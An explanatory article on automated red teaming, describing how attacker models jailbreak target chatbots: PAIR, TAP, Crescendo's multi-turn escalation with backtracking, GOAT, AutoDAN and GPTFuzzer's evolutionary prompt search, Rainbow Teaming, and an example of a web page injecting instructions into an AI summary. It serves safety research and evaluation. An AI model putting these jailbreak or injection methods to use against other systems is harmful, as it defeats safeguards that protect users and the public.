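# Generative models as automated adversaries against other models

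## The attacker, the target and the judge

Automated red teaming uses one generative model to find inputs on which another model fails. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, so that the owner learns of its failures before someone hostile does. People first red-teamed chatbots by hand, typing provocations and noting the responses. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used a second model to write the provocations.

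The attacker model generates inputs, the target model responds to them, and the judge decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a few lines of code, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. One model can fill more than one role. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large experiment of this kind. In it, the attacker and target were the same language model with different instructions, and a smaller related model was the judge.

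### Threat models and access

A successful attack is hard to interpret without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of access to the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, including the scores the target gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the most restricted level, also black-box, the attacker sees only the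 finished text. An attacker with poor access to the target can also develop an attack on another model and then try it on the target. If the attack succeeds, this is called transfer.

Threat models for language models fall into two broad types, depending on who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a company trains a homework assistant to explain essays but never to write them, a pupil who gets a complete essay by calling it a prop for the school play has jailbroken the assistant. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page with a pancake recipe, and the summary ends with a poem about ducks because the page's author added a line telling any AI reader to include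 one. The assistant failed by following the page author's instruction, although the poem itself broke no rule.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as Willison (2024) complained on a programming blog. The difference matters because jailbreaks, as Nasr and colleagues describe them, usually concern content harmful to the public, whereas injections harm a particular user, for instance by leaking private data, deleting files or sending emails the user never approved.

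### Counting successes

Studies usually summarize a set of attacks by the attack success rate (ASR). Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) give the classical formula in their survey of red teaming, *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, as the number of adversarial queries with which the target complied, divided by the number of queries in the test set. To determine whether the target complied, some studies search the reply for stock refusal phrases and others ask a language model to decide.

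They also differ in what they count. An attacker may try many wordings in pursuit of one goal, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally give the share of goals reached, despite a name that suggests a share of attacks. The notation ASR@k makes the rule explicit: a goal counts as reached if any of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

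1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 attempts, a figure that Chouldechova and colleagues derive for a published experiment with that many samples per goal. ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, also depends on how success is spread over the goals. If every attempt on each of 100 goals succeeds with probability 0.2, ASR@1 averages 20% and ASR@10 averages 89%. If attempts always succeed on 20 of the goals and never on the other 80, both figures are 20%. A success rate is close to uninterpretable without its k, even if the judge was right.

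### The loop

Nearly all automated attacks run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues abbreviate as PSSU (propose, score, select, update). The attacker proposes a batch of candidate inputs, the target replies to each one, and the judge scores the replies. The procedure selects the most promising candidates and uses them to update whatever produces the next batch. The loop repeats until a candidate succeeds or the budget runs out. A graded score, such as a classifier's probability, is more useful inside the loop than a yes or no, because it shows which early candidates came closest even if they all failed.

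The main difference between families of methods is what the update changes:

- A prompted attacker keeps its weights fixed. Its past attempts and their scores go back into its prompt, and it writes a revision.
- Evolutionary search changes a pool of prompts. High scorers stay in the pool, and a language model rewrites them into new variants.
- Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so that wordings like those that scored well become more probable.
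- Gradient methods need no model to write the attack. They use the target's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, and so require white-box access.

Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient methods unreliable for text because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, so they generally recommend working on the text directly. They fit human red teamers into the same loop, where a person proposes attacks and learns from the results.

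Lin and colleagues treat the attack as a search problem and add two more variables, the space searched and the goal. The search can cover whole prompts or only a suffix that the attacker appends to many prompts. The goal can be a reply that the judge will classify as harmful, or a proxy that is easier to compute, such as the probability that the target begins its reply by agreeing.

The judge used during the search can be different from the judge that counts the final successes. Any search that runs long enough against one scorer may start to find the scorer's mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

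### Image perturbations and hired provocateurs

Researchers routinely searched for inputs that break image recognition models well before chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change too small to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction for a picture. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and found that the same pictures tended to fool other networks, even ones trained on different data.

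Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a cheap way to make them, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the model's error would change with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the change to the image x, J is the cost that training minimises, θ is the model's weights, and y is the correct label. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. The attack needed only one gradient computation per image and did not use a generative model.

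Attacks that make small changes to an image's pixels don't carry over directly to text, because words can't be changed by such small amounts. Researchers adapted these attacks to text, but Perez and colleagues observed that the results generally looked arbitrary or unintelligible, so developers learned little from them about what ordinary users would encounter. Developers turned to people for readable attacks.

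People are good at writing attacks, but they are expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who produced 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At the lower rate, half a million conversations would cost $750,000. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Hand-written attacks are limited more by cost and coverage than by the skill of the people writing them. In 2025, the more than 500 human participants in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues collectively succeeded in every scenario they faced.

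### The 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted large numbers of natural-language test questions without anyone having to write them. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built from the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher by placing a hand-written sample conversation with a polite assistant before every exchange. That prompt was its main protection. The experiment predates the routine training of chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so its success rates are weak evidence of how easily a later model would fail.

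The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, which the researchers trained to recognise offensive replies. Its training examples came from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD), a collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. The judge's labels matched the human labels 84.5% of the time. The attacker was also Gopher, and it generated questions that might open a conversation. It used four methods, each after the first building on results of an earlier one.

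In *zero-shot generation*, the researchers gave the attacker only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They sampled half a million distinct questions this way. This method uses the proposing and scoring steps of the loop, but not selection or updating.

*Stochastic few-shot generation* put five of those zero-shot questions into the prompt as examples. It chose each question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r near 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r near 0.

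The researchers used *supervised learning* to train the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had succeeded, making a single pass through the data to preserve variety.

*Reinforcement learning* started from that trained attacker and repeated the full loop many times. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's score. It rises ever more steeply as r approaches 1, from about 0.7 at r = 0.5 to 4.6 at r = 0.99. To stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question, the researchers added a KL penalty, which grows as the attacker's distribution of outputs moves away from the starting model's. They tried penalty weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 (their alpha, usually called beta in later work).

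Of the half-million zero-shot questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew replies that the judge classified as offensive. To compare the methods, the researchers took 2,598 questions from each, because BAD contains that many opening questions by human writers. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question's wording overlaps with that of others from the same method, and with the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

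| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
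| Human writers (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Among the model-written question sets, those with higher success rates were less varied. With the strongest KL penalty, reinforcement learning roughly matched the human writers in both success rate and variety. Weakening the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate, to about 1,100 failures in 2,598 questions, but 78% of the attacker's questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had converged on variations of "What would you do if you were invisible?", and the target tended to answer with something unpleasant, such as spying on people. This attacker had the highest success rate of the six, but most of what it found was a single weakness. Later researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and much of their work has gone into preventing it.

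The attacker's size mattered less than one might expect. A 7-billion-parameter attacker, a fortieth the size, drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions. Few-shot examples raised this to 13.4% with almost no loss of variety, but 36% of the few-shot questions were themselves offensive, about the same share as for the human-written ones.

The results also suggested specific fixes. The target repeated a joke about dyslexic people, which the researchers traced to 546 occurrences in its training text. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in BAD, which is some evidence that the model-written questions covered topics the human writers had missed.

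The researchers then looked for other kinds of harm by changing the attacker's prompt or the judge. A check for 13 consecutive words shared with the training text found 1,709 replies that leaked training data. To test for phone numbers, they had the attacker ask for them and used a text pattern as the judge instead of an offensiveness classifier. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some were real people's mobile numbers. The same procedure for home addresses found one match, apparently invented. Perez and colleagues concluded that the risk was low, but that conclusion covers only questions like those the attacker generated. In longer conversations between the two models, offensive replies became more frequent over time, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

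The classifier used as the judge flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the target's replies. This error arose because the human provocateur always spoke first in the BAD conversations, so the classifier had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence. Putting "Hello" before each question moved the question to an even-numbered turn, and the flagged share fell by a factor of 3.5. The same classifier also identified the 18,444 failures, and Perez and colleagues advised having people or other classifiers confirm such a judge's findings where false alarms are common.

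They also recognised that outsiders, who need only one attack to work, could use the same method against a commercial model. But the owner's red team can query the model without rate limits, compare its replies with the private training data, and fix what it finds before release.

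## Attackers that are prompted and refine their attempts

The best-scoring attacker in the 2022 experiment improved because training changed its weights. A prompted attacker keeps its weights fixed, so whatever it learns about a target has to fit in its context, the text it reads before it writes the next attempt. Running one takes no training and no access to the target's weights. Its successes can come from what it learns in context, but also from the number of tries it gets and the ideas people put into its instructions.

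### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which several later methods extend. It works as follows:

1. A person states the goal, a reply that the target should refuse to give. The attacker's instructions contain this goal, a general strategy such as role-play, and examples of attacks with explanations of why they worked.
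2. The attacker writes one prompt.
3. The target replies. It sees only that prompt and none of the earlier ones.
4. The judge scores the reply, and a success ends the search.
5. After a failure, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's context. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve and then a revised prompt, which goes to the target as in step 3.

Suppose an attacker is trying to get a complete essay from the homework assistant described earlier. Its first prompt fails, but the assistant offers an outline. The attacker can learn from the outline how much help the assistant will give, whereas a score of zero would show only that the prompt had failed.

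PAIR runs many of these searches in parallel. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most three attempts each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Their main attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model, and their goals were the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. PAIR achieved 88% of the goals against the open-weight chatbot Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It achieved 4% against Llama 2, 3% against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2. Successes against Vicuna took 10 queries on average, and the typical run cost less than three cents. GCG, a gradient method, used about 256,000 queries per goal against Vicuna and achieved 56%.

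The judge was Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier. Chao and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. It missed 47% of the successes and counted 7% of the failures as successes. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often but counted 16% of the failures as successes, and Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount. PAIR can still reach the goal after a missed success, because the search continues and may find another.

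Much of PAIR's strength came from starting 30 separate streams, and refinement contributed less than the method's name suggests. Successes came most often on the first or second attempt in a stream, and further attempts brought diminishing returns. In streams longer than 50 attempts, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Removing the written assessment lowered the success rate against Vicuna only from 93% to 87%.

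### TAP

PAIR's streams run independently, so a promising one gets no more attempts than an unpromising one. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) addressed this with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes four revisions of every surviving prompt. Before the target sees them, an evaluator model deletes any that no longer ask for the original information. The target replies to the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts survive into the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning.

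Mehrotra and colleagues tested both methods on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older test set, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages per request.

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
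| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

To find out which change mattered, they removed each in turn and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times and needed only one run to succeed. Without the relevance check, success fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled, to 55.4, probably because irrelevant prompts took some of the ten surviving places from relevant ones.

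TAP sends fewer queries to the target but many more to the attacker and evaluator. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted every model call used to produce a test prompt. Against Llama 3.1 70B, TAP needed 762 calls and PAIR 26, and both succeeded 60% of the time. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded 66% of the time with 683 calls, and PAIR 53% with 27. TAP makes sense when access to the target is limited, such as for an outsider facing rate limits. A developer testing its own model may get more from running PAIR again.

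### Attacks that take a whole conversation

PAIR and TAP look for a single message that works. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) presents Crescendo, a multi-turn attack developed at Microsoft. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then escalates in small steps, each building on the target's last reply. No single message has to look harmful, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

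The earlier turns have a large effect on whether the model complies. Russinovich and colleagues used a three-turn conversation to try to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would open by agreeing. That probability was 99.9% for the last request after both earlier turns, and 17.3% when the first was left out.

In the automated version of Crescendo, GPT-4 writes the questions for up to ten rounds. When the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused question from the target's conversation, keeps it in the attacker's record and tries another, up to ten times. This backtracking requires the attacker to be able to edit the conversation, as some chat interfaces allow. Over ten runs on each of the 50 AdvBench requests, Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of runs and on 98% of requests at least once. PAIR,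 also with GPT-4 as its attacker, succeeded in 40% of runs and on 76% of requests at least once.

A defence that stops single-message attacks may fail against attacks spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined circuit breakers, which in earlier work had limited a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo runs against this defence succeeded 54.2% of the time according to a model judge, though the judge's verdicts sometimes differed from the researchers'.

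Crescendo remains in use through PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming toolkit, but its settings vary between studies, which makes reported success rates hard to compare. The circuit-breaker experiment allowed ten turns and ten backtracks, whereas *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two backtracks.

In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker more choice. The instructions for their Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), built at Meta, describe seven known attack techniques, which the attacker can combine or switch between. At each turn, it writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy and a message, but the target sees only the message. In successful attacks on Llama 3.1, it usually opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques later.

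With conversations capped at five turns, GOAT's ASR@10 on JailbreakBench was 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2 7B it was 85%, where PAIR had reached 4% on the same 100 goals. The two experiments also used different attackers and judges, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the conversational format. GOAT beat Crescendo with the same attacker model and turn limit, but Crescendo escalates gradually and needs more turns to reach its best results. The judge also checked every reply, up to 50 per goal, so even a low false-positive rate can add some false successes.

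### Remembering what worked

All of these attackers start from scratch on each new goal. Zhou and colleagues' AutoRedTeamer instead keeps a record of earlier test prompts, the attacks used on them, and each attack's success rate and cost. A separate short-term record lists what it has already tried on the current prompt. For a new prompt, the system looks up similar earlier cases, and a language model chooses the next attack, balancing proven attack combinations against little-used ones.

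A second agent adds to the library of attacks. It searches recent papers, scores each method for novelty and reported performance, and writes code for the promising ones. It also proposes new combinations of published ideas. If an attack succeeds on fewer than 30% of trial prompts, the agent revises it.

The library began with four existing attacks, including PAIR, and the agent added eight. On 240 prompts from HarmBench, another public test set, the full system reached 82% against Llama 3.1 70B. It reached 75% with only the original four attacks and 78% with only the agent's additions. Zhou and colleagues also tested some of the original attacks alone, and the best of these, a jailbreak written by a human expert, reached 63%. Choosing among the original attacks and combining them therefore added about 12 percentage points over that jailbreak, and the new attacks added another seven.

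AutoRedTeamer reached 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4% for PAIR and 5% for TAP. The expert's fixed prompt reached 14% against the same model without any search. Against GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo, another system that discovers its own strategies, scored 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%, but its preparation took about 60,000 model calls, compared with 82 calls for AutoRedTeamer.

### Independent and sequential attempts

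Developers can now buy or download prompted attackers as ready-made services. According to *GreyZone* (2026), some runs of these services send a single attack, and others send a sequence that adapts to earlier replies. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at OpenAI. The paper mainly studies an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, but this experiment used a prompted helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

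Each test contained a rule in a high-priority message, such as the system prompt, and an empty slot in a lower-priority one, such as the user's message. The attacker had to fill the slot with text that made the target, a GPT-5-series model, break the rule. It made either N independent attempts or N sequential attempts with the results of earlier ones in its context. Success rates rose with N in both conditions, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its lead was larger when N was high.

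A little probability shows why. Let pᵢ be the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. The earlier formula for at least one success in k attempts then becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

For independent attempts at one goal, every pᵢ is the same. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. If feedback raises the chance by one percentage point per attempt, from 5% on the first to 24% on the twentieth, that probability is 96%. Feedback matters most on goals where the attacker's usual approach never works, because independent attempts keep failing, whereas an attacker that sees its failures can try something else.

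The sequential attacker may also have had better information. Its tool for querying the target could return the target's whole sequence of actions, its token probabilities and feedback from judge models. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of this information and of making attempts in sequence.

PAIR's results seem to show the opposite, since Chao and colleagues did best with many short streams. One plausible explanation is that a 2023 model used a long history of failures poorly and began to repeat itself, while a 2026 model uses it better. Wallace and colleagues found a similar benefit with GPT-5.5 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote one attack without querying the target, and did considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks.

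### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models write out a plan before they answer, which might make elaborate instructions unnecessary. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested four of them as attackers against nine target models. The researchers wrote 70 harmful goals in seven categories and put each one in the attacker's system prompt, with advice on persuasion and on handling refusals. The attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with each target without further help. Three language models scored all 25,200 replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. On a sample of 100 replies, the models' average scores closely matched the researchers'.

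The overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. A goal counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at any turn, so each goal had 360 chances. Individual replies reached the top score much less often, with rates ranging from 2.31% in the drugs category to 7.89% in the cybercrime category. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score against at least one target on 90% of goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply on 90% of goals and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

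Two control experiments tested whether the attackers were responsible. When the researchers put the goals directly to the targets, the average score was below 0.5. When they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one non-reasoning attacker. The replies obtained by Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, scored lower on average than those obtained by DeepSeek-V3 (0.55 against 0.885). GOAT had also succeeded with a general-purpose model that wrote out its reasoning only because its instructions required it.

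The researchers also tested a simple defence against DeepSeek-R1. They appended a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had sought harmful help. Only 5 of 900 attacking messages then drew a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how often the instruction made targets refuse legitimate requests.

### Refusal, drift and borrowed ideas

An attacker trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to attack. GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three attackers that Chao and colleagues tried, with a 69% success rate against Vicuna, compared with 88% for Mixtral. They suspected that this was due to its safety training and its trouble keeping to the required format. In the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had obtained a jailbreak and withdrew. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target,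 or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Judges can have the same problem. In the Crescendo experiments, GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a reply had completed the task but declined to call it a success, so Russinovich and colleagues added a second judge to review the first one's reasoning. If nobody checks for these failures, they make the target look safer than it is. Pavlova and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues both used a helpful-only attacker, which reduces the problem.

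An attacker's prompts also drift from the original goal. Each revision tends to keep whatever got a more compliant reply, and the easiest way to get one is to ask for something less objectionable. TAP deletes prompts that have drifted, and AutoRedTeamer replaces them with new ones. The final judge also has to compare the reply with the original goal, or it may count an answer to an easier question as a success.

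The dependence on human ideas is harder to remove. When Chao and colleagues took the example attacks out of PAIR's instructions, its success rate against Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%, and the attacks became more direct and less creative. GOAT's seven techniques came from human testers and published research, and AutoRedTeamer looks for new attacks in papers. Even the reasoning models appeared unable to succeed when Hagendorff and colleagues gave them only a brief order to jailbreak the target. With full instructions, they mostly used the persuasive strategies those instructions suggested. Pavlova and colleagues designed GOAT to cover known risks at scale while human testers look for new ones.

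## Evolutionary search over prompts

PAIR and TAP refine a handful of prompts at a time, while evolutionary search works on a larger pool. The first evolutionary methods used the pool to produce one strong attack. Later ones keep many different attacks to avoid the loss of variety that Perez and colleagues saw when their attacker settled on questions about invisibility.

### A genetic algorithm on text

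A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score. It then selects parents, favouring the fitter candidates, and makes offspring from them. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation changes part of one. The offspring replace most of the old population, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the population consists of prompts for getting a complete essay from the homework assistant. One prompt opens by calling the essay a prop for the school play, and another ends by asking for a single paragraph at a time. Crossover might combine that opening with that ending, and mutation might then reword a sentence. If the new prompt gets more of the essay from the assistant than either parent did, it is more likely to become a parent in the next round.

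Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, applied this method to jailbreaks. They took one jailbreak that an internet user had written and had GPT-4 reword it many times to make the starting population. A prompt's fitness was S = log P, where P is the probability that the target begins its reply with a set phrase of agreement. Computing P requires the target's token probabilities, and Liu and colleagues treat their attack as white-box. The fittest tenth of the prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm fills the remaining places with parents, drawing prompt i with probability

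e^(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Sⱼ).

Since S is the logarithm of P, e^S equals P. A prompt with a 2% chance of drawing agreement is therefore twice as likely to become a parent as one with a 1% chance. Each parent has a 50% chance of exchanging sentences with another, and each offspring has a 1% chance of being reworded by GPT-4. A fuller version of the algorithm also works on single words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms.

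The original jailbreak succeeded against Llama 2 7B on 2% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, GCG on 45% and the fuller AutoDAN on 61%, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. AutoDAN's prompts were also much more readable than GCG's, with an average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, of 54 compared with 1,028. A filter that rejected high-perplexity prompts reduced GCG's success rate to zero and left AutoDAN's unchanged. Prompts developed on Llama 2 succeeded 66% of the time against GPT-3.5 but less than 1% against GPT-4.

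### Language models as mutation operators

Random edits work well in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones crash it, but they work badly on prompts. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *GPTFUZZER* that edits designed for binary data tend to turn a sentence into nonsense, which is unlikely to jailbreak anything. Swapping in synonyms does less damage but can't change the prompt's story. A language model can reword a prompt without changing its meaning, or write a new story in the same style. Because it samples its output, it also gives a different result each time.

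When Liu and colleagues replaced the synonym swaps in AutoDAN with rewording by GPT-4, its success rate against Llama 2 rose from 42% to 56%. In a smaller test on 100 requests, they changed only the method for varying the starting population, and the success rate was 51% with GPT-4 and 33% with synonyms. GPT-4 reworded only 1% of the offspring, so much of its benefit probably came from the better starting population.

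GPTFuzzer, built by Yu and colleagues, evolves a population of jailbreak templates, each with a slot for any question, starting with 77 that people had written. In every round, ChatGPT alters one template by following one of five instructions: write a new one in the same style, merge it with another, add material at the start, shorten it, or rephrase it. The new template joins the population if it gets the target model to answer at least one question, according to a small classifier that the researchers trained on hand-labelled replies. The search needs only black-box access to the target model.

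Choosing which template to alter involves a trade-off between templates that have worked and templates that the search has hardly tried. One standard rule chooses the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward, n is how often the search has chosen it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c sets the weight on exploration. With c = 1 and N = 100, a template with an average reward of 0.6 after 49 tries scores 1.03, while one with an average of 0.2 after four tries scores 1.56 and goes next. This rule can still concentrate on the descendants of one early success. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the templates in a family tree, reduced the reward for long lines of descent, and sometimes returned to an ancestor.

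Against Llama 2 7B, the best human template worked on 20% of 100 questions, and the best five together on 47%. After 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 60% and its best five on 87%. The comparison slightly favours the search, because 50,000 queries are enough to try 500 new templates on all 100 questions, and the best of 500 will look better than the best of the 77 human templates even if they are no better on average. But when the search started only from human templates that had never worked on Llama 2, its best template still reached 53%, so the alterations clearly helped. Of the instructions used alone, merging worked best (47%) and shortening worst (23%).

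Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the new templates often shared expressions or structures, and that finding novel attack patterns remained very difficult. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer on newer models using *OpenRT*, a toolkit of 37 published attacks. Against GPT-5.2, AutoDAN succeeded on 2% of requests and GPTFuzzer on 11%, but GPTFuzzer succeeded on 97.5% against Mistral Large 3.

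### MAP-Elites and Rainbow Teaming

A genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with relatives of the fittest candidate. Quality-diversity search instead looks for the best solution of each kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses features on which solutions can differ, and these become the axes of a grid called the archive. Each cell holds the best solution found so far for one combination of feature values. A new solution competes only with the solution already in its cell, so a strong solution can't displace weaker ones of other kinds.

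*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies this algorithm to attacks on language models. Its archive has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, along one axis and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

Suppose the search draws a parent prompt at random and gets one from the cell for criminal planning by role play. It also draws a destination cell, favouring those whose current prompts work poorly, and gets fraud and scams by misspellings. The mutator, a Llama 2 70B model with sample rewrites in its instructions, changes the prompt's subject to fraud and then adds the misspellings. If the result overlaps too much with the parent's wording, the search discards it. Otherwise the target replies, and a judge compares that reply with the target's reply to the prompt already in the destination cell. The judge,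 also Llama 2 70B, receives only the replies and votes several times, with their order swapped to cancel any preference for either position. The new prompt replaces the current one if it drew the less safe reply; otherwise the search discards it. Either way, the parent stays in its own cell and can produce offspring for other cells later.

Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical scores because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher. They also cite earlier evidence that language models' judgements match people's more often when comparing two replies than when grading one.

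After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archive's prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the 100 prompts that remained after a long selection, so they are much higher than the success rate of a typical attempt. On average, the prompts were about half as successful against other models as against the one they were developed on, but this varied widely. Prompts developed on Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time against GPT-4o, while those developed on Mistral succeeded 1% of the time against Llama 2.

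The method is less suited to specific goals. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested it on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, using the same attacker model, succeeded on 11 and one, respectively.

The archive's variety depends heavily on the check for overlapping wording. The categories are not mutually exclusive, so slightly changed versions of one strong prompt can fill many cells. Removing the check raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU, the measure of shared wording used in the 2022 experiment, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

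### Training on the archive

An archive of successful attacks can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks on Llama 2 7B, 1,500 prompts in total, and used 12 of the archives for training. They had Llama 2 70B write a safe refusal to each prompt and trained the smaller model on the prompts and refusals. The attack success rate on the three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero, and scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

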